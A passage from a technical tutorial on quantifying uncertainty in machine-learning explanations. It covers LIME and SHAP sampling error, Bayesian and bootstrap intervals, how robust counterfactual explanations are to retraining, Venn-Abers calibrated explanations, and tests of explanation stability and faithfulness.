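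In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using the same random forest each time. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. LIME's method for choosing features makes this worse, because a small difference in the sample can change which of two similar features enters the surrogate first.

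*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions fixing the random seed as a way to get consistent explanations. A fixed seed makes an audit repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the explanation.

### Put an interval around the surrogate's coefficients

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the sampling error from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the surrogate as a Bayesian regression. For a perturbation $z$ with weight $\pi(z)$, they assume that the model's prediction $f(z)$ is a linear function plus an error:

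$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

The coefficients $\phi$ are the explanation. If the rows of $Z$ are the perturbations, the diagonal matrix $\Pi$ holds their weights and $y$ lists the model's predictions, the posterior has a closed form:

$$\hat\phi=VZ^{\top}\Pi y,\qquad V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \operatorname{sd}(\phi_j)\approx\sqrt{V_{jj}\,s^2}$$

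Here $s^2$ is roughly the surrogate's weighted average squared error. With many perturbations, the 95% credible interval for a coefficient is about $\hat\phi_j\pm1.96$ standard deviations. The interval is wide when there are few perturbations or when a linear function fits the model badly.

The same formula gives the number of perturbations needed for an interval of $\pm h$. If each feature is present in half the perturbations and the average weight is $\bar\pi$, then:

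$$N\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi}\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

Suppose a first batch of 200 perturbations gives $s^2=0.02$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$ (invented numbers). An interval of ±0.02 then needs about 1,537 perturbations in total, or 1,337 more. An interval of ±0.01 needs about 6,147 in total. Slack and colleagues call $h$ the interval's width, but in their derivation it is half the width, so a total width of 0.1 corresponds to $h=0.05$.

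The required number varies a lot between cases. For images of a handwritten 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and went up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A single default will therefore waste computation on some cases and leave the explanations for others too noisy.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals on two tabular datasets, COMPAS (reoffending) and German Credit, and on images of handwritten digits and photographs. The 95% intervals computed from 100 perturbations contained the coefficients computed from 10,000 perturbations in 91% to 97% of cases for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence that the intervals measure sampling error, but it cannot show that a linear surrogate describes the model well, because the reference coefficients came from the same kind of surrogate.

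S-LIME, a method by Zhou and colleagues, lets practitioners test the feature ranking directly. Each time it adds a feature to the surrogate, it compares the two leading candidates. If the gap between them is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME draws four times as many perturbations. The number of perturbations needs an upper limit, because drawing more would never separate two features with equal local effects.

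For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes stopping sampling when the largest standard deviation of the attribution estimates is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. The *shapr* package (2025) adapts this rule to many cases at once and estimates the standard deviations by resampling the feature combinations.

### Choose more informative perturbations

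Random perturbations can repeat what earlier ones have already shown. BayesLIME has an option called focused sampling, which favours perturbations whose predictions the surrogate is least sure about. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that this rule ignores how far a candidate is from the case. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest value of:

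$$\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$$

The second factor measures how uncertain the surrogate still is in the direction of $z$. In an invented example, a nearby candidate has a weight of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and a distant one has a weight of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8. Focused sampling would favour the distant candidate, but EAGLE picks the nearby one because its weight times its uncertainty is larger (0.18 versus 0.08). Chugh and colleagues prove that this rule gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the coefficients from one more perturbation.

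EAGLE was compared with eight other methods on six datasets, using 50 cases from each and up to 500 perturbations per explanation. The table shows how much the top five features overlapped between runs, using the same measure as the power-quality tests. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME with focused sampling | EAGLE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
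| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 0.721 (Tilia) |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 0.783 (Tilia) |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.648 (BayLIME) |
| MNIST digits | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.749 (US-LIME) |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) |

EAGLE had the highest score on four datasets and the second highest on the other two. Tilia replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree, and GLIME draws its perturbations closer to the case. The baseline DLIME scored only 0.12 to 0.41 on the tabular datasets, which seems odd for a method that avoids random perturbations, so it may not have been run as its designers intended.

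EAGLE needed 310 to 390 perturbations to shrink $V$ as much as BayesLIME did with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. EAGLE's rule is designed to shrink $V$, so this comparison favors it. Whether features keep their signs and ranks between runs is a more informative measure. On this measure, EAGLE usually matched BayesLIME's score at 500 perturbations with 60 to 240.

Neither $V$ nor the weights depend on the model's predictions, so EAGLE would choose the same perturbations for any model given the same candidates. It therefore cannot concentrate on places where a particular model's predictions change sharply.

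Choosing perturbations also takes time. With 500 perturbations on COMPAS, an explanation took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 8.2 with EAGLE and 14.6 with BayesLIME. If LIME's running time kept growing at the same rate, it could process roughly 40,000 random perturbations in the time EAGLE took. EAGLE is therefore most useful when each prediction is slow or expensive. For other models, using more random perturbations is probably enough.

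### When nobody can query the model

An auditor may have only a file of past inputs and predictions. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, use this procedure:

1. Find the $m$ recorded cases closest to the one that needs explaining.
2. Draw a random subset of them, such as 90%, and fit a polynomial to the model's predictions for that subset.
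3. Record the polynomial's slope for each feature at the case. For a category, record the change in its prediction when the category changes.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

They tested this bootstrap method on an artificial function whose true slopes they could calculate. Standard regression intervals and a version of BayesLIME adapted to the fixed file did not exceed about 80% coverage unless the intervals became very wide. The bootstrap could reach higher coverage as its intervals widened. This test is harder than Slack and colleagues' because the target was the function's true slope rather than the best-fitting surrogate.

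Ahn and colleagues call the results "uncertainty intervals" because they are not guaranteed to have 95% coverage. Their width depends heavily on the settings. Random subsets that each contain 90% of a set of cases overlap heavily, so they give similar results. For a simple average, the spread across such subsets is a third of the usual standard error, while 50% subsets give about the right spread. Regression slopes should behave similarly. A larger neighbourhood can also narrow the interval while making the explanation worse, because a polynomial that cannot fit the model's curves flattens out.

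They also applied the method to random forests for German Credit and COMPAS and to a neural network for spam. The spam data have 57 features, so a quadratic with all interactions has 1,711 coefficients, but each subset contained only 135 emails. As written, the algorithm has no unique solution there, and the reported slopes must depend on which of the possible fits the software returns. These demonstrations had no known correct answers to check the intervals against.

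### Split the variance between models and runs

All these intervals describe one fixed model. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in BayesLIME's coefficients falls to zero as the number of perturbations grows. With enough perturbations, an interval for the first model in the pneumonia illustration would narrow to the −4 points that model attributes to asthma, even though the sign differs in two of the other models. When Chugh and colleagues say that EAGLE reduces epistemic uncertainty, they mean uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients, not about which model is right.

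The law of total variance separates the two parts. For an attribution $e$ and model parameters $\theta$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(\mathbb E[e\mid\theta]\bigr)}_{\text{between models}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(e\mid\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{between runs on one model}}$$

Chen and colleagues include this formula in their framework, but their power-quality experiment used one LIME run per sampled model, which gives only the total. Estimating each part directly requires several runs per model. Here is an invented example with 20 models and 10 runs on each:

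1. Explain the same case 10 times with every model, using a new seed for each run.
2. Calculate the variance of each model's 10 runs and average the 20 results. This gives 0.04.
3. Average each model's runs and calculate the variance of the 20 averages. This gives 0.09.
4. Subtract the sampling noise that remains in those averages, $0.04/10=0.004$. The between-model variance is $0.09-0.004=0.086$.

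A single run on a randomly chosen model therefore has a variance of $0.086+0.04=0.126$, of which 68% comes from differences between models. A practitioner who ran the method once per model and attributed all the spread to the models would overstate the between-model variance by nearly half. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual estimate is zero.

If the model averages are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the 0.086 estimate runs from about 0.05 to 0.19. With the same total of 200 explanations, using 100 models with two runs each would roughly halve the standard error, from 0.029 to 0.015, but would require training or sampling 80 more models.

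BayesLIME allows an approximation that takes less computation. An analyst can run it once per model, calculate the variance of the 20 estimates, and subtract the average variance that BayesLIME reports. In the example, this would give about $0.126-0.04=0.086$. The approximation works only if BayesLIME's intervals have the right width.

| Action | Variance between models | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
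| Use ten times as many perturbations | Stays at 0.086 | Falls to about 0.004 |
| Average ten runs on each model | Stays at 0.086 | Falls to 0.004 |
| Collect more relevant training data | Usually falls | May change little |
| Explain more models | Same size, but a better estimate | Same size, but a better estimate |
| Fix the seed | No change | Hidden, not reduced |

EAGLE and S-LIME also reduce only the variance between runs. In this example, removing all of that variance would lower the standard deviation of a single explanation only from 0.35 to 0.29.

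### Report the choices that sampling cannot settle

Some differences between explanations come from how the explanation procedure is implemented, rather than from the models or the random draws. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) lists this implementation as a separate source of uncertainty, which includes the baseline, the perturbation distribution and the neighbourhood size.

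SHAP's rule for filling in absent features can change an explanation substantially. Suppose a model's prediction is twice the result of blood test 1, and test 2 always gives the same result as test 1. If SHAP fills in absent features independently of the known ones, test 1 gets all the credit. If it fills them in conditional on the known ones, as *shapr* does, each test gets half, because either result can be inferred from the other. Both answers are exact, so more sampling would not remove the difference. The independent rule shows which input the model uses, while the conditional rule shows how informative each result is about the prediction.

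Settings can also change how certain an explanation looks. In one test by Slack and colleagues, a strong prior belief that the surrogate fitted almost perfectly reduced the coverage of BayesLIME's 95% intervals to 72%. They recommend weak priors.

To report sensitivity to these choices, a practitioner can repeat the nested design under each defensible setting and keep the results separate. The figures in this example for KernelSHAP are invented:

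| Setting | Mean attribution | Standard deviation between models | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of all patients, absent features filled in independently | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Baseline of patients of the same age, filled in independently | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Baseline of all patients, filled in conditionally | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Averaging the three rows would mean little because each row is the answer to a different question. The practitioner should choose the main setting before seeing the results, based on what the doctor needs to know. If the sign changes under another defensible setting, as it does here, the practitioner should report this next to the attribution.

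## Produce counterfactual explanations that state their uncertainty

A feature attribution tells a rejected loan applicant what counted against them, while a counterfactual explanation tells them what to change. The usual method looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. For a case $x$ and a model $f$, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the basic search as:

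$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\;\lambda\,d(x,z)+(1-\lambda)\,d_H(x,z)\quad\text{subject to } f(z)\neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $d_H$ is the share of features that change, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and changing few features. The search stops at the decision boundary or just past it, because going further would make the change larger. But the predictions of equally good models tend to differ most for cases near the boundary.

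### A change that works in half of the models

In the two-feature example with independent weights, a lender rejects any score above 2, and the applicant's mean score is 2.6. Feature 1 has a mean weight of 2, so lowering the feature by 0.3 brings the mean score to 2. The new score has a standard deviation of 1.25 across the plausible models and falls below 2 in only half of them.

For a reduction of $r$ in feature 1, the share of models that would accept the applicant is:

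$$P(\text{accept})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-(2.6-2r)}{\sqrt{0.25(1-r)^2+1.44}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Reduction in feature 1 | Models that accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 1.07 | 90% |
| 1.29 | 95% |

Nearly a third of the models would accept the applicant with no change at all, so the smallest counterfactual adds only 18 percentage points.

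Changing feature 2 alone is worse. The fitted model would accept the applicant if feature 2 fell from 2 to just below 0. But feature 2 has a positive weight in only 69% of the models, so no reduction in it, however large, can succeed in more than 69% of them.

Lowering feature 1 by 0.8 and feature 2 by 0.5 also succeeds in about 90% of the models. The straight-line distance of this change is 0.94, which is smaller than the reduction of 1.07, but the two reductions add up to 1.3, which is larger. The best counterfactual therefore depends on the distance measure, which may have little to do with how hard the changes are for the applicant.

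The applicant has to make the larger change, although the uncertainty comes from the lender's model. If the lender recommends 1.07, every applicant has to make more than three times the smaller change, and half of them would have succeeded with 0.3. If it recommends 0.3, half of the applicants make an effort and still get rejected. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each unit by which they lower feature 1 subtracts $c$ from that value. The larger change is better when $9-1.07c$ exceeds $5-0.3c$, which happens when $c$ is below about 5.2. The lender rarely knows $c$, so it seems fairer to show several changes with their chances of success and let the applicant choose. A lender could also promise to honour its recommendation for a fixed period, which would move the risk of a model update from the applicant to the lender.

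### How often counterfactuals survive retraining

Real counterfactuals are about as fragile as this example suggests. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets and generated counterfactuals for people or items with an unfavourable prediction. They then tested every counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. The changes included new random starting weights, resampled training data, extra data, flipped labels, different architectures and small random shifts in the parameters.

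The table gives the share of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all the changes, for credit applications (HELOC) and breast cancer. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: still valid | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (standard search) | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
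| Nearest neighbour | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

Resampling the training data, the most disruptive change, altered only 4.9% of ordinary test predictions on average, yet between a third and a half of the standard counterfactuals failed, depending on the dataset. An accuracy check after retraining could easily miss this, because few ordinary cases lie as close to the decision boundary as these counterfactuals do.

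Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that methods whose counterfactuals survive retraining usually require larger changes from people. That holds for most rows, but APΔS is an exception. On HELOC, its counterfactuals require less change than those from the standard search and survive far more often, so some of the standard method's fragility can be avoided without requiring more change from applicants. The strict version of RobX requires 43% more change from HELOC applicants than the balanced version, with no measurable gain in survival.

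Results for APΔS also show that whether a counterfactual stays valid depends heavily on how the model is updated. APΔS tests each counterfactual against small random shifts in the network's parameters. On breast cancer, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under such shifts, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights, which its formal guarantee is not meant to cover. The same caution applies to *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), which derives a bound on validity for a given size of model change. Forel and colleagues' method for random forests, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), bounds the chance that randomness in retraining invalidates a counterfactual.

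Survival rates can also mislead when they leave out counterfactuals that were invalid from the start. On a wine quality dataset, 93% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME survived the model change. But only 73% of the counterfactuals it returned were valid for the original model, so 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked before and after the change.

The benchmark probably overstates how well all the methods would work in practice. Its extra training data came from the same population as the original data, so it did not test what happens when the economy or the patients change. It also assumed that people could change every feature.

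### Build uncertainty into the search

Sokol and colleagues propose steering the search for counterfactuals away from regions where the classes overlap, which have high aleatoric uncertainty, and from regions with few training cases, where epistemic uncertainty is often high.

The two-feature example shows how a counterfactual can move into such a region. The weights have a correlation of −0.8, so their errors partly cancel in the original prediction. Lowering feature 1 by 1.07 and leaving feature 2 unchanged removes this cancellation and raises the prediction's standard deviation from 0.85 to 1.23. If the two features are blood tests that usually rise and fall together, the counterfactual describes a patient whose combination of results is rare in the training data.

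The method works as follows:

1. Start at the original case and sample points in a small ball around it.
2. Add up the epistemic uncertainty of these points ($EU_B$) and their aleatoric uncertainty ($AU_B$), using the entropy formulas for an ensemble.
3. Move the case a small step in the direction that most increases the objective below.
4. Repeat until the ensemble gives the target class $c$ a chosen probability, or the search reaches its step limit.

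While the target class has a probability below 0.5, the objective is:

$$\log p(c\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{EU_B}$$

From 0.5 upwards, it becomes:

$$\log p(c\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{EU_B}-\lambda_2 e^{AU_B}-\lambda_2\bigl(\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+\lVert x-x'\rVert_2\bigr)$$

The search therefore avoids unfamiliar regions from the start, but penalises class overlap and distance only after it crosses the boundary. A second version has no explicit distance penalty and relies on uncertainty alone. Considering a point's neighbourhood as well as the point also gives some protection to people who don't follow a recommendation exactly.

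A simpler way to use an ensemble is through its average probability for the target class. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) proves that maximising this average also minimises the ensemble's total uncertainty. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set a minimum for it. Splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts gives more control, but it relies on the model separating them reasonably well.

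Sokol and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets with ensembles of 20 networks. Three of the datasets show the trade-off clearly:

| Dataset | Uncertainty only: target probability | Uncertainty only: distance | With distance: target probability | With distance: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 0.98 | 5.4 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| Titanic | 0.99 | 58.4 | 0.51 | 3.8 |

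The uncertainty-only version finds points that the ensemble is confident about, but some are too far away for anyone to act on. The distance penalty makes the changes more realistic but moves the counterfactuals closer to the decision boundary. On the Titanic data, the average target probability is 0.51, which leaves almost no margin for a model update.

Sokol and colleagues call the distance version highly competitive with four existing methods. It often is on their six measures, although one of those methods, CLUE, found counterfactuals on only one dataset. The experiments didn't measure whether counterfactuals survive retraining, so they don't show that the approach produces more robust ones. The type of ensemble also matters, because the main results use one designed to produce better uncertainty estimates. With an ordinary deep ensemble, changing which uncertainty the search minimised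 made almost no difference.

### Calibrated Explanations

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, take a different route. They work with a single model and put an interval around the predicted probability before and after a feature changes. The intervals come from Venn-Abers calibration:

1. Set aside labelled calibration cases and record the model's score for each.
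2. Add the new case with an assumed outcome of 0. Fit an isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises. The fitted value for the new case is $p_0$.
3. Repeat with an assumed outcome of 1 to get $p_1$.
4. Report the interval from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with the single estimate $p=p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$.

In this invented example there are eight calibration cases, and the new patient has a score of 0.55:

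| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.55** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **?** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit if the new outcome is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit if the new outcome is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | **0.67** | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Where the outcomes fall as the scores rise, the regression averages neighbouring cases. The patient's interval is 0.40 to 0.67, and the single estimate is $0.67/1.27\approx0.53$.

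The method then changes one feature at a time and repeats the calibration. Suppose the patient has a blood test result above 4, and replacing it with a value of 4 or less lowers the score to 0.25. The same eight cases now give an interval of 0 to 0.60 and an estimate of 0.38. The feature's weight is the difference between the two estimates, and its interval comes from subtracting the ends of the new interval from the original estimate:

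$$w=p-p'=0.15,\qquad [\,p-p'_1,\;p-p'_0\,]=[-0.07,\;0.53]$$

A practitioner can present this result in two ways:

- **Factual rule:** a result above 4 adds 0.15 to the probability (−0.07 to 0.53).
- **Counterfactual rule:** with a result of 4 or below, the probability would be 0.38 (0 to 0.60).

If the doctor treats patients above 0.5, the single estimate suggests that the change would alter the decision, but the interval extends above 0.5, so the decision might stay the same. These intervals are wide because there are only eight calibration cases.

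For a numerical feature, the method tries the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the calibration values on the other side of the threshold and averages the results. The rule therefore describes typical values of 4 or below, and the prediction may change much less for a patient who only gets down to 3.9. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not find the smallest change that alters the prediction. Its counterfactual rules are more like a list of "what if" results than the minimal changes in the loan example, and some of them do not cross the decision threshold.

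The interval for the weight also omits the uncertainty in the original estimate, treating 0.53 as exact even though it has its own interval of [0.40, 0.67]. Letting both probabilities vary would widen the weight's interval from [−0.07, 0.53] to [−0.20, 0.67].

In tests on 25 datasets, repeating the method on the same model and calibration cases gave practically identical weights, because the method draws no random perturbations. When Löfström and colleagues resampled the training and calibration data and refitted the model, the variance of the most influential feature's weight averaged 0.015 for one type of model and 0.012 for the other. They call this fairly robust because the models' own probabilities had a similar variance, about 0.016. But a variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12. In their diabetes example, the most influential feature, glucose, had a weight of 0.11,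 so variation of that size could change the weight's sign.

### What the calibration guarantee covers

The calibration guarantee applies to the pair of probabilities, not to the single estimate that combines them. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains that $p_0$ is the probability to use if the true outcome is 0, and $p_1$ is the one to use if it is 1. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the probability that matches the true outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is.

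Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that the interval must contain the true probability. As with prediction sets, this guarantee holds only on average, not for each individual patient. If half of the patients with a certain score have a 10% risk and the other half a 90% risk, a narrow interval around 50% contains no patient's actual risk.

The guarantee is even weaker for the rules. A patient with an artificially altered blood test did not come from the same population as the calibration cases, so the altered case may not be exchangeable with them. The interval of 0 to 0.60 reasonably indicates how much calibration data the model has near that score, but it has no guaranteed coverage. It also describes one fixed model, so a narrow interval does not mean that the counterfactual will still work after retraining. To show that, a practitioner would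 have to repeat the procedure across an ensemble or a set of retrained models and report how often the recommended change still works.

### A changed prediction may leave the outcome unchanged

The methods in this section estimate how the prediction would change, but they don't establish that the outcome would change too. For example, a counterfactual search on the pneumonia model could report that a high-risk patient would have had a lower risk with a history of asthma. Checking whether models agree, or whether they are calibrated on the same hospitals' records, would not expose this error.

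Sokol and colleagues leave causal modelling out of their method and suggest that checks for plausibility and actionability can substitute for it. Those checks would remove the asthma recommendation, since nobody can choose to acquire a medical history. But they would not catch every case, because a drug might bring a blood urea reading back to normal without treating the illness that raised it. The new reading would be plausible and achievable, and the predicted risk would fall while the patient stayed just as ill.

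A loan applicant who closes an unused credit line may get the loan because the score has changed, even if their ability to repay has not. If many applicants do this, the score will predict repayment less well, and the lender may retrain the model and make the advice obsolete. A patient, by contrast, gains nothing if only the score improves. The doctor's screen should therefore show "the predicted risk would fall to 38%", and use "your risk would fall" only for changes whose effect a trial or causal study has measured.

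## Test whether explanations and their error bars can be relied on

Attributions and their error bars can look convincing and still be wrong, so both need testing before anyone acts on them. The easiest tests only require rerunning the explanation, while the most demanding one requires a simulation for which the practitioner already knows the correct attributions.

### Stability

A stability test changes something that should matter little and measures how far the explanation moves. It is worth trying three changes separately: small noise in the input, a new random seed for the explanation method, and a retrained model. For two explanations $e$ and $e'$ of a case with $d$ features, these are common measures:

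| Measure | Formula | Score if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\lVert e-e'\rVert_2$ | 0 |
| Rank agreement (Spearman) | $1-\dfrac{6\sum_i (R_i-R_i')^2}{d(d^2-1)}$ | 1 |
| Overlap of top features | $\dfrac{\lvert T\cap T'\rvert}{\lvert T\cup T'\rvert}$ | 1 |

$R_i$ is the rank of feature $i$ by the absolute size of its attribution, and $T$ is the set of top features. The measures can disagree. Suppose a model attributes 4 points of risk to age, −3 to asthma, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three blood tests (invented numbers):

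| Change | Distance | Rank agreement | Overlap of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first and third blood tests swap attributions | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Asthma goes from −3 to +3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two rank-based measures are very sensitive to blood tests that hardly matter, and they do not detect the change in asthma because they do not account for signs. A practitioner should therefore also report the distance and how often each sign stays the same.

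Adding noise the size of ordinary measurement error to the input should not change the signs or order of the features that a doctor will read. This test is misleading when the noise also changes the prediction, because the explanation should then change too. If rerunning the method with a new random seed changes the explanation, the method needs more perturbations.

Retraining needs a different condition, because equally accurate models may actually use different features. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that networks with very similar accuracy but different training seeds gave clearly different feature importances, while changing the seed of the explanation method caused only minor variation. An explanation may therefore change after retraining, as long as its error bars were generally wide enough to cover the change. A 90% interval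 should contain the attributions from about 90% of newly trained models that were not used to compute it. These models should differ in training data as well as seed.

### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

A display that showed "age +4, asthma −3" for every patient, whatever the model did, would score perfectly on all three measures under all three changes. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this point about stability metrics in general.

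*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) rules out such explanations with an extra condition. For some constant $c>0$ and all cases $x'$ near $x$:

$$d\bigl(E(x),E(x')\bigr)\ge c\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $d$ a distance, so the explanation has to change whenever the prediction does. A constant explanation fails this condition, but so do some correct ones, such as the weights of a linear model, which describe the model exactly and are the same for every case. The contributions $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$ satisfy the condition, so the condition suits contributions better than slopes. The paper also proves that no explanation can satisfy the condition and remain stable at a point where the prediction jumps, as can happen in a decision tree, so an unstable explanation there may describe the model accurately.

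Smoothing an explanation by averaging it with those of nearby cases makes it more stable, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this can drastically reduce its faithfulness to the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) finds that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness. Since faithfulness can rise or fall, a practitioner should check it after any smoothing.

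Stability still has some value. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a reader can learn about the model's behaviour nearby from a gradient if they also know how slowly the gradient changes. This holds only if the explanation is the model's actual gradient, which stability alone cannot show.

### Dependence on the model

To check whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, a practitioner can replace the model's weights with random ones and explain the same case again. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures the change as:

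$$\text{degradation}=1-\lvert\operatorname{corr}(e,e_{\text{random}})\rvert$$

A score near 1 is a pass. A score near 0 means the explanation would look much the same if the model had learned nothing. Because of the absolute value, an explanation whose signs all flipped would also score 0, so the raw correlation is worth reporting too. A second version of the test uses a new model trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues proposed both versions in 2018, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can pass both and still be useless for the task.

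The results also depend on the setting. Integrated gradients did poorly in earlier work but fairly well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which randomised all the weights of an Earth-system model at once. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image network left the maps from a method called SplitLRP almost unchanged (rank correlation about 1.00). The paper attributes this failure to exploding gradients in the method's calculations, so practitioners should check whether a failure has a technical cause.

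Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye extended both tests to error bars in 2024. They expect the standard deviation of an explanation to rise as more layers receive random weights, and to be higher for a model trained on random labels than for one trained on real labels. On California house prices they got these results:

| | Guided backpropagation: random weights | Guided backpropagation: random labels | LIME: random weights | LIME: random labels |
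|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Flipout (a normal distribution for each weight) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect (switches off weights, not units) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout and ensembles always pass, but dropout failed two of its four tests here. The comparison also favours ensembles, because the members of an ensemble differ in every layer, while the researchers applied the other methods only to the last layer where possible.

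Their image results, which cover only dropout, are harder to interpret. They counted dropout as passing because the maps became less like the originals, which is not the condition they had set. With integrated gradients, the map of standard deviations became almost blank as the weights became random, which suggests the uncertainty fell. Random weights can shrink all the attributions, and the error bars with them, so dividing the standard deviation by the typical size of the attributions would make the test fairer.

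Passing the test for error bars doesn't validate the explanation itself. Guided backpropagation is the best-known method to fail the original weight test, yet it passed the error-bar test with ensembles, so both tests are worth running.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the features it ranks highly really drive the prediction. The deletion test replaces features with baseline values, starting with the largest attribution, and records the prediction $f_k$ after $k$ replacements. The score is the area under that curve:

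$$\text{area}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

In the two-feature example, with contributions of 2.0 and 0.6, removing feature 1 first takes the prediction from 2.6 to 0.6 and then to 0, for an area of 0.95. The opposite order gives 1.65, so a random order averages 1.30. To pass, an explanation of a high prediction should have a clearly smaller area than random orders.

Testing an explanation by removing features can mislead because it creates cases that the model never saw in training, such as a patient with a normal value for one blood test and an extreme value for another that always moves with it. The prediction may then change because the case is unusual rather than because the removed features mattered. If two features carry the same information, removing one may barely change the prediction even though the model relies on both.

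*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proposes a measure called infidelity, which perturbs the input many times and averages the squared difference between the change in the model's output that the attributions imply and the change that occurs. The result depends on which perturbations the practitioner chooses.

### Coverage of explanation intervals

None of these tests shows whether a 90% interval contains the right attribution 90% of the time. That requires a definition of "right", and there are at least three candidates. One is the surrogate's coefficient with unlimited perturbations, the target that BayesLIME's intervals roughly covered. Another is the true slope of the fixed function being explained, which those intervals covered much less often. The third is the attribution that the real relationship between features and outcome would give. Intervals that include model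 uncertainty should aim at the third, which is known only in a simulation:

1. Choose a function with known attributions, and generate features that are as correlated as the real ones.
2. Generate outcomes with realistic noise, fit the models, explain a fixed case and record the 90% interval for each feature.
3. Repeat this with $R$ new training sets, and calculate the coverage for each feature $j$:

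$$\text{coverage}_j=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf 1\{\ell_{jr}\le a_j\le u_{jr}\}$$

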